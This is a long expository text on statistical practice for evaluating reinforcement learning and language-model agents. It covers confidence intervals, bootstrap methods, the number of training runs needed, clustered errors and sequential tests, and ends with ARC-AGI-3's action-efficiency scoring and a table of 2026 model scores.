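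However, the IQM also ignores the lowest scores. If the lowest score fell from 0.0 to −4.0, the mean would drop to 0.5 but the IQM would still be 0.65. Patterson and colleagues found rare but catastrophic failures of deep Q-networks in nearly every environment they tested. They therefore think the IQM is most useful across many environments, where some games are trivially easy or practically impossible. In a transfer test, the discarded scores may come from the games in which transfer failed, so researchers who report the IQM should also show the low scores.

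A performance profile plots, for each possible threshold, the share of all runs that scored above it. In the example, half of the runs scored above 0.6 and an eighth above 1.0. If one method's curve is higher at every threshold, that method is better by any sensible summary of the pooled scores, but on large benchmarks the curves usually cross.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of another on a randomly chosen game. Suppose three runs of method X score 3, 5 and 8 on one game, and three runs of method Y score 2, 4 and 6. X wins six of the nine possible pairings, so the estimate for that game is 67%, regardless of the size of each win.

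Agarwal and colleagues applied this measure to published Procgen results, with ten runs per game. For several methods claimed to be better, the probability of improvement was only 50–70%. UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating Prioritized Level Replay, despite a claim that it was better. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a probability of 70% corresponds to a difference in mean scores of about 0.74 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of that size on a single game would take about 30 runs per method, though combining 16 games increases the power.

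To show the uncertainty in such summaries, Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each game, draw as many scores as there were runs, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the IQM of the resulting set of scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile as the 95% confidence interval.

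"Stratified" means that every draw contains as many runs of each game as the original data. In a check with 200 runs of DER, these intervals had close to the intended coverage with about ten or more runs per game, but were too narrow with three.

Colas and colleagues advise against bootstrap tests with fewer than 50 runs, but their advice concerns a single task, where the ordinary bootstrap interval for a mean is much too narrow in small samples. With five runs, that interval is about 63% as wide as the corresponding t interval. Combining 26 games averages out much of the error in estimating the spread. A smaller bias remains because resampling makes the standard error about 18% too small with three runs per game and 5% too small with ten.

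The two groups also disagree about significance tests. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting intervals and the size of the difference instead of test results, because a non-significant result doesn't show that two methods are equal, and a trivial difference becomes significant with enough runs. A power calculation is useful with either approach, since the number of runs also determines how wide the interval will be.

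### Why one study asks for 100 runs

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Position* that far more runs are needed. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small environments and treated the resulting distributions as the truth. They then simulated 1,000 experiments at each of several sample sizes and checked how often the bootstrap intervals were wrong. When all environments counted equally, the intervals needed at least 100 runs per algorithm and environment to be trustworthy. They estimate that this takes at least 20 to 50 times as much computation as the one to five runs common in highly cited papers. The exact threshold is uncertain, because their text gives 100 runs for equal weights but the caption of the relevant graph gives 50.

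Their standard is stricter than the earlier advice mainly because it requires all eight intervals to contain the true values at once. If each interval were right 95% of the time independently, all eight would be right only 66% of the time. Jordan and colleagues therefore divided the permitted 5% error by 112, the number of algorithm–environment combinations. With 10,000 bootstrap samples, each end of an interval then depends on roughly the two most extreme samples. A bootstrap from a few runs estimates these extremes especially poorly because it can't produce a score outside the range of those runs.

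They also used the mean, which includes the failures that the IQM leaves out. They expressed each score relative to other algorithms' average performance, which the experimenter must also estimate.

Even a trustworthy interval may be too wide to settle a comparison. With 100 runs and equal weights, the average interval was about 0.15 wide on a scale where scores mostly fall between 0 and 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs unless it was clearly ahead. Identifying it became easier with more environments, and often with fewer algorithms.

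The figure of 100 does not apply directly to most studies in this field. Seven of the eight algorithms were classical methods and the other was PPO, and the environments were small tasks such as balancing a pole or crossing a grid. The scores measured performance on the training task, not in unseen contexts. A transfer study that compares two methods also needs a much milder correction than one that ranks eight. For a single method's IQM over 26 games, Agarwal and colleagues' check supports about ten runs per game, although it also tested agents on the games they were trained on.

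The reasoning does carry over. Ranking many methods, using few environments or including rare failures all require more runs. Researchers can check their own case by training one method many times on a version of the benchmark that needs little compute, drawing small groups from those runs, and counting how often the groups' intervals contain the average of all the runs.

### Experiments that can run only once

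The largest experiments often can't meet even the milder standards. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five standard-length training runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time.

The main defence of a single run is that it can prove something is possible. If one agent learns a task that no agent has learned before, more runs could show how reliably the method works but wouldn't change that result. Patterson and colleagues distinguish such demonstrations from scientific studies of how algorithms behave. They value both, but think it harmful to treat one as the other. A single run can also be defended when a company plans to deploy the one agent it has trained, because the company needs to know how that agent performs and can find out by testing it in many contexts.

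Large projects also make comparative claims, such as that one component of an agent improved its score. Testing in more contexts can't support such a claim, so *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) count training runs rather than test questions when they compare language models. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that faster computers will solve the problem, because benchmarks become more demanding too.

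Single-run comparisons like those in the AdA study can detect very large effects. If the standard deviation between runs is already known and is the same for both variants, the difference between two single runs is significant when it exceeds about 2.8 standard deviations. The comparison has 80% power when the true difference is about 4 standard deviations.

Jordan and colleagues propose asking different questions when only one run is feasible. A researcher can save the agent partway through training, continue briefly with one exploration method, then return to the saved point and try another. This can show what each method does at that stage of training, but not which would produce the better agent after a full run. They also argue that experiments on how an algorithm works deserve more attention. In their survey of 144 empirical papers from a major conference in 2022, 91% compared performance,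 while only 35% included such an experiment.

### How many runs recent papers use

Practice still varies widely. *DyJR* (2026) trains language models to solve mathematical problems, while *CIG* (2026) studies exploration. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tests learning from comparisons instead of numerical rewards, mostly on small control tasks. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) uses a 5 × 5 grid in which a hidden sequence of events changes how the environment works. For each number of runs, the table shows the smallest standardised difference that a comparison on a single task could detect with 80% power, under the earlier assumptions.

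| Example | Runs per method | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| *DyJR*, main comparison | 3 | 3.1 |
| *CIG* | 5 | 2.0 |
| *Ordinal Credit Assignment* | 10 | 1.3 |
| Corazza and colleagues | 50 | 0.6 |

These examples are not a survey, but they are consistent with the transfer studies from 2025 and 2026 described earlier, most of which used five to ten runs. *DyJR* reports the spread between its three runs, labels its single-run experiments and doesn't claim statistical significance, which is a reasonable way to present so few runs. *CIG* follows Agarwal and colleagues in reporting the IQM with stratified bootstrap intervals, which show the uncertainty but may be somewhat too narrow with five runs.

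### Cheaper designs

Researchers can sometimes reduce the number of runs by pairing each run of one method with a run of the other that has the same starting conditions. If the paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the number of runs needed is roughly proportional to 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs runs by seed, with up to 24 pairs. The weak correlation in Agarwal and colleagues' repeated runs suggests that sharing only a seed number may not help much in deep reinforcement learning. It is more promising to share more of the setup, such as a pretrained starting network or a random set of training levels. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proposes starting all methods from the same checkpoint and using the same data splits.

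Another option is to reuse published runs. Agarwal and colleagues released all 100 runs per game for the algorithms in their Atari study. With 100 existing runs of a baseline, detecting a standardised difference of 1 takes about nine runs of the new method, instead of 17 runs of each method. The comparison is fair only if the benchmark version, training budget and test procedure match.

Testing each agent for longer can also help, up to a point. Suppose the true success rates of different runs average about 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 100 test attempts per run, chance adds another 5 points of error, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of about 7.1 points and the comparison needs twice as many runs as it would without that error. With 1,000 attempts, the standard deviation falls to about 5.2 points, and further testing hardly helps.

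An adaptive design starts with a few runs and adds more only while the result is unclear. Repeating an ordinary test at the 5% level after each batch raises the false-positive rate, which reaches about 14% after five tests. A valid adaptive test therefore uses a stricter threshold each time. *AdaStop* (2023) introduces adaptive testing for comparing deep reinforcement learning agents. An adaptive design saves the most runs when one method is far better, because the experiment can then stop early.

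Fast parallel simulators shorten each run. Jordan and colleagues consider rigorous benchmarking practical only if a run takes a few minutes and thousands of processor cores are available. At the speed in the earlier example, where 20 million steps took 200 seconds, one machine could complete 100 runs in under six hours. The 2,048 copies of an environment that PPO uses at once still count as one run, because they all train the same network.

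## What can a confidence interval show about transfer or adaptation?

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions of an experiment. The conclusions it supports therefore depend on what changes between repetitions. Agarwal and colleagues define a repetition as a new set of training runs. A repetition could also use new attempts by one trained policy or new test contexts, and the same scores can then give a much wider or narrower interval.

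New attempts matter to a company deploying the one agent it has trained, while new runs matter to a researcher choosing between training methods. New contexts matter to anyone who expects to use the agent on other levels or in other homes. Readers can't tell which of these an unlabelled "±" in a table covers. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) labels its ± values as variation between four rounds of sampled answers, not between training runs.

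### Four sources of variation

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured these sources separately. An agent in a small grid world has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball, and it sees only the cells in front of it. Reveron-Fonseca trained a network with memory and a smaller one without it, 30 times each, and tested every run on the same 64 unseen maps. The tests were then repeated three times with the weights fixed.

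If R training runs each make N attempts in the same M contexts, the variance of the average score is

Var = σ²(run)/R + σ²(context)/M + σ²(run × context)/(RM) + σ²(attempt)/(RMN)

The first term reflects how much runs differ in overall ability, and the second how much contexts differ in difficulty. The third, the interaction, accounts for maps that are easy for one run but hard for another. The last covers luck within a single attempt. The square root of the total is the standard error. With many runs and contexts, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval.

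The network without memory succeeded in about 59% of attempts. Its four variances were 0.0032 for runs, 0.0911 for maps, 0.0184 for the interaction and 0.1313 for attempts. With one attempt per map, the formula gives the following intervals in percentage points.

| Design | Claim about the maps tested | Claim about new maps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 runs, all on the same 64 maps | ±2.7 | ±7.9 |
| 300 runs, all on the same 64 maps | ±0.8 | ±7.4 |
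| 30 runs, all on the same 1,000 maps | ±2.1 | ±2.8 |
| 30 runs, each on its own 64 maps | not applicable | ±3.0 |

Using ten times as many runs hardly narrows the interval for a claim about new maps, because all the runs share the sampling error of the same 64 maps. The last row shows a nested design, in which each run has its own test contexts. This divides the context variance by RM instead of M, so the interval shrinks from ±7.9 to ±3.0 with the same number of attempts.

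When two methods play the same maps, the general difficulty of those maps cancels out of the comparison. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about language-model agents that share a task or software. But a map may suit one method better than the other, and that effect doesn't cancel. Reveron-Fonseca estimates that measuring the difference between the two networks to within 5 points takes 21 pairs of runs if the result is meant to cover only the 64 test maps, and 178 if it is meant to cover maps in general.

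These proportions don't apply to other experiments. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), differences between continuous-control tasks account for about 75% of the variance for one group of methods and 24–45% for another. Researchers can estimate the proportions for their own benchmark from a small pilot that tests each saved agent several times.

### Why more attempts can't replace training runs

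Suppose a method's training runs differ in true expected score with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the returns of a single agent vary from attempt to attempt with a standard deviation of 5. A researcher trains five agents and averages each one's attempts into a single score. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the 95% interval is

average ± 2.776 × s/√5

The multiplier is 2.776 instead of 1.96 because five scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. It comes from Student's t-distribution, which is appropriate here if scores are roughly normally distributed.

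| Attempts per run | Typical standard deviation of the five scores | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.41 | ±1.76 |
| 100 | 1.12 | ±1.39 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | ±1.24 |

More attempts narrow the interval towards ±1.24 but no further, because the remaining spread is between the runs. If the researcher treated all 50,000 attempts as independent, the interval would be about ±0.04. That would be fair for describing these five agents, but it is 28 times too narrow for a claim about the training method.

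Real experiments show the same limit. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) concludes that adding attempts to the common setup for continuous-control tasks, ten runs with ten attempts each, would not reduce the variance much. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, testing every run three times instead of once only reduces the number of paired runs needed to detect a 5-point difference from 43 to 36.

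In *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train policies to steer tiny magnetic robots through simulated blood vessels. They follow most of the advice above, including averaging within each run before comparing runs, but they use the multiplier 1.96 with only five or ten runs. If scores are normally distributed, such intervals capture the true average about 88% of the time with five runs and 92% with ten, rather than the intended 95%. A bootstrap gave similar intervals, but this offers little reassurance because ordinary bootstrap intervals are also too narrow with so few runs.

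### Intervals for the gap and the gain

The generalisation gap and the adaptation gain are both differences between two scores of the same trained agent. A run that happened to produce a good agent will often score well on both sides of the subtraction, so the researcher should subtract within each run first and then compute the interval from the differences. If the two scores have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is

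s(difference) = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

If both standard deviations are 1.0 and the correlation is 0.8, the standard deviation of the paired differences is √0.4, or about 0.63. For five runs, the interval is ±2.776 × 0.63/√5, or about ±0.79. A researcher who wrongly treated the ten scores as independent would get ±1.46.

In the earlier example, agent A scored 9.0 in training contexts, 6.0 on its first attempt in test contexts and 7.5 after ten attempts. If these are averages over five runs with the spread just described, the paired interval is 2.2 to 3.8 for the gap of 3.0 between training and the first test attempt, and 0.7 to 2.3 for the gain of 1.5 over the ten attempts. Treating the scores as independent widens the interval for the gain to 0.04 to 2.96. Its lower end is then barely above zero, so the evidence of adaptation is much weaker.

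Pairing doesn't always narrow the interval. With a correlation of 0.5 the paired interval is ±1.24, but with no correlation it is ±1.76, wider than the ±1.46 from the wrong calculation. A weak or negative correlation is quite possible for an adaptation gain, because an agent that explores boldly may score badly at first and well later. The paired interval is still the right one, since the two scores come from the same agent.

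An agent's first and later attempts take place in the same test contexts, so the general difficulty of those contexts cancels out of the gain. It does not cancel out of the gap, which compares performance in training contexts with performance in different ones. If every run uses the same 200 training levels and the same test levels, the paired interval leaves out the variation that comes from which levels happened to be used for training and which for testing. Choosing a new split for each run, as Cobbe and colleagues did with training levels in their main CoinRun experiment, includes that variation in the spread between runs.

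### Does A adapt better than B?

Suppose method B improves from 5.8 to 6.4, a gain of 0.6, also over five runs and with the same spread. Its interval is −0.2 to 1.4. A's interval excludes zero and B's doesn't, so it is tempting to conclude that A adapts better. That claim is about a different quantity:

(A's later score − A's first score) − (B's later score − B's first score)

The estimated difference is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. For separate runs of each method, the interval is ±0.92, or −0.02 to 1.82. So the data show that A improves, but they don't quite establish that it improves more than B.

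Corazza and colleagues provide a real example with the same structure, although their gain comes from a change to the algorithm and not from test experience. The change, called counterfactual updates, lets an agent learn several things from each step. In one task, it raised the final return of their method by 2.6 points (interval 2.4 to 2.7) and that of a baseline by 2.3 points (interval 2.1 to 2.5). They give no interval for the difference between these gains, so a reader can't tell whether their method really benefits more. All the variants share the same 50 seeds, so this interval would be easy to compute from the difference between the two gains on each seed.

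Two separate 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the averages is significant. If two independent averages have the same standard error, their intervals overlap until the averages are 3.92 standard errors apart, but the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once they are 2.77 standard errors apart. Jordan and colleagues require intervals not to overlap before they call two algorithms different, a cautious rule that misses some real differences. Agarwal and colleagues advise computing the interval for the difference whenever the separate ones overlap.

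Overlap is even less informative for paired scores. Agent A's separate intervals are 4.8 to 7.2 on the first attempt and 6.3 to 8.7 after ten attempts. They overlap, but the paired interval for the gain is well above zero.

### Bands around a curve

Papers often draw an adaptation or learning curve with a shaded 95% band. Corazza et al. and Sun et al. both compute the band separately at each point of the training curve. Such a pointwise band has a 95% chance of containing the true score at any one point chosen in advance, but a lower chance of containing the whole true curve. For ten points, that chance would be about 60% if the errors were independent, and it approaches 95% only if the errors at all ten points rise and fall together.

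This matters when someone searches the curve for a pattern, such as the attempt at which A overtakes B. A simultaneous band is wide enough to contain the entire curve in 95% of repetitions. For ten points, the simplest method is to use a 99.5% interval at each, which keeps the chance that any of them misses to at most 5%. With a standard deviation of 1.0, each interval widens from ±1.24 to ±2.50 for five runs, but only from ±0.47 to ±0.71 for 20 runs.

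That method usually makes the band wider than necessary, since the same agents produce every point and their errors are related. A bootstrap can take this into account:

1. Resample whole runs, keeping each run's curve intact.
2. Compute the new average curve, and find the point where it lies furthest from the original average, measured in standard errors.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the distance that 95% of the samples stay within.
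4. Draw the band at that many standard errors from the original curve, at every point.

This still needs a fair number of runs, for the same reasons as other bootstraps. With only five runs, it is better to choose one or two amounts of test experience in advance and report intervals for those.

A smooth training curve can still be inaccurate. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a curve which uses the same questions at every checkpoint does not show the noise from the choice of questions. Likewise, an easy set of test levels raises the whole curve without making it more jagged.

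### Unreached thresholds and ceilings

The time an agent takes to reach a threshold is hard to average when some runs never reach it. Suppose five runs are each allowed ten attempts, and four reach the threshold after 2, 3, 3 and 6 attempts, but the fifth doesn't reach it. The average over the successful runs is 3.5. Counting the unsuccessful run as ten gives 4.8, which is the average number of attempts used when each run is capped at ten. This average is meaningful as long as the paper states the limit, and an ordinary confidence interval over runs can be computed for it. The median over all five runs is 3, however long the fifth would have taken.

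Leaving out failed runs would make a comparison of two agents in Reveron-Fonseca's results badly misleading. One agent had its memory erased at every step, and 2 of its 20 runs reached the threshold, after a median of 240,000 training steps. The other saw its last four observations and the time, and 5 of its 10 runs reached the threshold, after a median of 270,000 steps. The first agent was faster by the median of its successful runs, but 90% of its runs did not reach the threshold within the 300,000 steps allowed, compared with 50% for the second.

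Researchers can also report the share of runs that succeed. The Wilson interval suits such proportions. If the measured share is p̂ among n runs, the interval contains every true rate p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

In Reveron-Fonseca's main experiment, 26 of 30 runs with memory reached the threshold and none of the 30 without it did. The Wilson intervals are 70% to 95% and 0% to 11%.

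The verdict on whether an individual run reached the threshold can be unreliable. When Reveron-Fonseca repeated the tests of the saved agents, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. About 76% of the variation in this verdict came from chance during testing. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that reach the threshold would take 93 pairs of runs, compared with 11 pairs for the same difference in final success. Repeated testing helps a lot with this verdict, unlike with final success, and testing each checkpoint three times reduces the 93 pairs to 46.

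When failed runs cluster at a very low score, a single average mixes how often runs succeed with how well successful runs score. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) analyses the two separately for language-model agents, counting a run as successful if it clears a minimum hurdle. The score comparison includes only successful runs, so it should be read alongside the success rate.

If all 50 runs succeed, their standard deviation is zero, and both the t interval and the bootstrap interval shrink to exactly 100%. For this case, Corazza and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which gives 92.9% to 100%.

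A confidence interval can't show which scale to use when success rates are near a ceiling. Suppose practice raises agent A's success rate from 50% to 70% and agent B's from 90% to 98%. A gains 20 points and B gains 8, but dividing each gain by the possible gain, as before, gives 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B. With enough data, an interval for the difference in points would show that A improves more, while an interval for the difference in these ratios would show that B does. Researchers therefore need to choose the scale before they see the results, based on what matters in use.

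### Many tasks and budgets at once

Comparing two methods on 16 games after five amounts of practice produces 80 intervals. If the methods were equally good everywhere, about four of the 95% intervals would still exclude zero. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids this problem for that comparison. For the others, Holm's method limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, as the Bonferroni correction does, and is never less powerful. With m tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/m, the next smallest at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. That test and all the remaining ones count as not significant.

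Reveron-Fonseca planned three main comparisons and counted all three in Holm's correction, although one was never run. One tested whether memory improved the score by at least 15 points. The network with memory had beaten a smaller one without it by 25 points (confidence interval 21 to 30). That interval was accurate about the size of the difference but couldn't show its cause, because the network with memory was also larger and could keep track of how much time was left. When Reveron-Fonseca compared it with a memoryless network of equal size that was given the current time step, the difference fell to 3.3 points (0.9 to 6.0). This was still significant after the correction (p = 0.041), but far below the 15 points set in advance.

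Whether a correction for multiple comparisons is necessary depends on the claim. A researcher who claims that A is better on at least one game, and names the game, needs a correction because each game tested was another chance of a false positive. A claim that A is better on every game needs no correction if each test is significant at the 5% level. If that claim is false, A is no better on at least one game, and the test for that game has at most a 5% chance of giving a false positive.

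### One fixed robot policy

Sometimes the question concerns only one trained policy. Suppose a robot succeeds in 40 of 50 trials. The 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is about 67% to 89%. The interval extends down to 67% because a policy with that true success rate would have a standard error of 6.6 points over 50 trials, which puts the measured 80% just within 1.96 standard errors.

These numbers match an experiment in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025). A two-armed robot had learned from 150 human demonstrations to clean up a spill. It succeeded in 80% of 50 trials with a towel and mug like those in the demonstrations. With a different towel and a taller mug, the same policy succeeded in 28% of 50 trials, with a confidence interval of 17% to 42%. This is strong evidence that changing the objects hurts this policy, but it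 can't show whether the success rate of a policy from another training run would fall as much.

A difference this large becomes obvious long before the fiftieth trial, and each trial takes a person's time. But testing after every trial has the same problem as testing after every batch of training runs. In Snyder and colleagues' simulations, Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates, produced too many false alarms when used like this. Their alternative, STEP, is a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks at the data:

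1. The evaluator chooses a false-alarm rate, such as 5%, and a maximum number of trials per policy, such as 500.
2. After each trial of both policies, the evaluator counts the successes of each so far.
3. A rule computed in advance determines whether those counts are enough to declare one policy better. If not, the evaluator runs another trial.
4. If the maximum is reached without a decision, the comparison remains undecided.

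STEP spreads the permitted risk of a false alarm evenly over the trials. With a permitted risk of 5% and 500 trials, the risk may grow by at most 0.01 percentage points per trial. Within that limit, an optimisation program makes the set of counts that end the test as large as possible. It checks the limit over a fine grid of success rates that two equally good policies might share.

Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to existing sets of robot trials to see when it would have stopped. The ranges in the table come from setting the maximum at 50, 200 or 500 trials.

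| Comparison | Success rates | Trials per condition before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, familiar and unfamiliar objects | 80% and 28% | 8–13 |
| Late and early checkpoint of one training run | 92% and 56% | 19–23 |
| One policy, fewer and more distracting objects | 68% and 59% | Undecided after 100 |
| Two different robot models | 76% and 68% | Undecided after 100 |

If the rates in the last two rows were exactly right, a reliable decision would take about 500 trials per condition, roughly ten times as many as robot studies usually run. The inconclusive results don't show that distracting objects are harmless or that the two models are equally good.

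A test that stops early can show which condition is better, but it doesn't reliably estimate the difference. Because it stops as soon as the lead is large enough, it tends to stop when chance has exaggerated the lead, and an ordinary 95% interval computed then no longer has 95% coverage. An evaluator who needs to know the size of the drop should fix the number of trials in advance or use an interval designed for sequential data. STEP also handles only success or failure, so it can't compare returns or partial credit.

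### Attempts clustered by task

The 50 trials with familiar objects used ten starting arrangements, five times each. The interval of 67% to 89% is calculated as if all the trials were independent. Suppose the robot had succeeded every time from eight arrangements and never from the other two. Repeating each arrangement would then have added no information about new ones, so the interval should be based on 8 successes in 10, which gives 49% to 94%.

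Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, deals with this problem in tests of language models, where several questions may concern the same passage of text. The solution is a clustered standard error. The researcher adds up the deviations from the overall average within each cluster before squaring them:

SE(clustered) = (1/n) √( Σ over clusters of (sum of the cluster's deviations)² )

where n is the total number of scores. In the robot example, each of the eight successful arrangements contributes a sum of 5 × 0.2 = 1, and each of the two failures a sum of 5 × (−0.8) = −4. The squares add up to 40, so the clustered standard error is √40/50, or 12.6 points. The ordinary formula gives 5.7. If success had nothing to do with the arrangement, the two would usually be similar. The method needs a reasonable number of clusters, and ten is rather few.

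The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on a test with each mathematics problem translated into several languages, and 1.10 on another reading test. In a transfer test, the cluster would be a level or task that the agent attempts several times. To compare two agents on the same tasks, a researcher applies the same formula to the differences between their scores.

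Wang later measured how much precision paired comparisons gain on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If a researcher compares only overall averages, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Comparing them problem by problem, and averaging many answers to each, reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a bootstrap that resamples whole questions, because different wordings of one question are not independent. *evalci* (2026) is a software library for paired and clustered comparisons.

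Clustering by task misses any error that affects all tasks. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied tests in which another language model grades the answers. Scores vary with the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions, but ordinary standard errors don't include this variation. In two applications, they were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding data made the coverage of the ordinary intervals worse, because the intervals shrank while the error from using a single grader stayed the same.

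## How is adaptation measured in language-model agents?

A researcher who trains an agent on Procgen knows exactly which 200 levels it has played. Outsiders don't know exactly what a commercial language model has learned from, because its vast collection of training text, code and practice problems is mostly undisclosed. Without a known set of training contexts, nobody can calculate a generalisation gap or easily tell whether a game is new to the model.

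Language-model agents also differ in where they store what they learn. During a test, the model's weights normally stay fixed, and the model keeps nothing between requests. It can use earlier experience only if that experience is in its prompt, the text it receives with each request. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the prompt, stores any notes and sends the model's chosen action to the environment. In the earlier list of what a test can supply, this counts as changing only the agent's memory, although the harness's designer helps decide what goes into that memory.

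### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs AI benchmarks, released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). At each turn, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and takes one action, such as pressing a key, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by trying things. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players must rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

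Each game has several levels, starting with an easy tutorial. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and withheld the other 110. It uses 55 of these, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models over the internet, and reserves the remaining 55 for a competition.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game once, without instructions. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did. Because everyone was playing for the first time, the baseline includes the actions people took to find out how the game worked. The data released with ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* cover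 458 participants.

A score on one of these games reflects both how well a player handles unfamiliar rules and how well it learns them during play. A complete play-through is zero-shot under Kirk and colleagues' definition because it is a single first attempt by an agent with memory. But the rules are new to the player only in the first level. By the fifth, it has had four levels of practice with them, though never on the same layout.

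An agent can also solve a level without learning from it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes, among other failures, a model that beats a level but can't use that success to choose better actions afterwards. *Learn2Play Bench* measures improvement more directly by using repeated text games, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 a model's learning has to show up within a single play-through.

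### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3's main measure is action efficiency, which compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people needed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*, published after a trial version in 2025, described this as a measure of how well a player turns information from the environment into a working strategy. Every action counts, including those used to explore. A model can reason for any length of time between actions without lowering its score, although longer reasoning costs more to run.

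If people needed h actions for a level and the agent needed a, the agent's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions. An agent that takes 100 has an efficiency of 10/100, or 0.1, and squaring this gives a score of 0.01, or 1%. An agent that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 10 scores 100%. Capping efficiency at 1.15 stops an agent that finds a two-action trick from dominating the average. According to The Decoder, the cap was 1.0 at launch, so beating the human baseline earned nothing extra. The current formula applies the cap before squaring, which allows a level score of up to 132%, but *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum as 115%.

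The score for a game with n levels is a weighted average in which level l has weight l:

E = Σ l · Sₗ / Σ l

Both sums run over all n levels, and an unfinished level scores zero. In a game with five levels, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15. The game score also cannot exceed the combined weight of the completed levels, so an agent that finishes four of the five can score at most 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the unweighted average over games.

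The following agents play a five-level game in which the human baseline is always 10 actions.

| Agent | Actions on levels 1 to 5 | Total actions | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow start | 40, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 90 | 84% |
| Slow finish | 10, 10, 10, 20, 40 | 90 | 49% |
| Always slow | 18, 18, 18, 18, 18 | 90 | 31% |
| Always close to the baseline | 11, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 55 | 83% |

The first three agents use the same number of actions but get very different scores. The weights are the same as in Lou and colleagues' late-weighted average, so a slow start lowers the score only a little. The first and last agents score almost the same, and only their scores on individual levels show that one learned a great deal during the game while the other played well from the beginning.

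To limit costs, the foundation stops an agent that uses five times the human baseline on a level. The agent that needed 100 actions would therefore be stopped after 50 and score zero instead of 1%. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed in five times as many actions would earn only 4%. That is true of the level itself, but an agent has to complete each level to reach the next, so the limit can greatly lower the score of an agent that is slow to understand one level and then plays well. Suppose an agent needs 60 actions for the second level and 10 for each of the others. It would score 87% without the limit, but 7% if the limit ends the game on the second level.

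OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. One reason the average is below 100% is that the baseline for a level leaves out everyone who failed to complete it. Squaring also lowers most people's scores, since someone who needs 20% more actions than the baseline on every level gets only 69%. A forum comment in *momom2's Shortform* criticises the baseline as noisy and the squaring as arbitrary. The foundation uses squaring because an agent taking twice as many actions as people would otherwise get half marks, which it considers too generous.

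### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

When the benchmark came out, the best of four leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The table shows how scores on the semi-private games changed through 2026. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, while the Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a model's developer built for it.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
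|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

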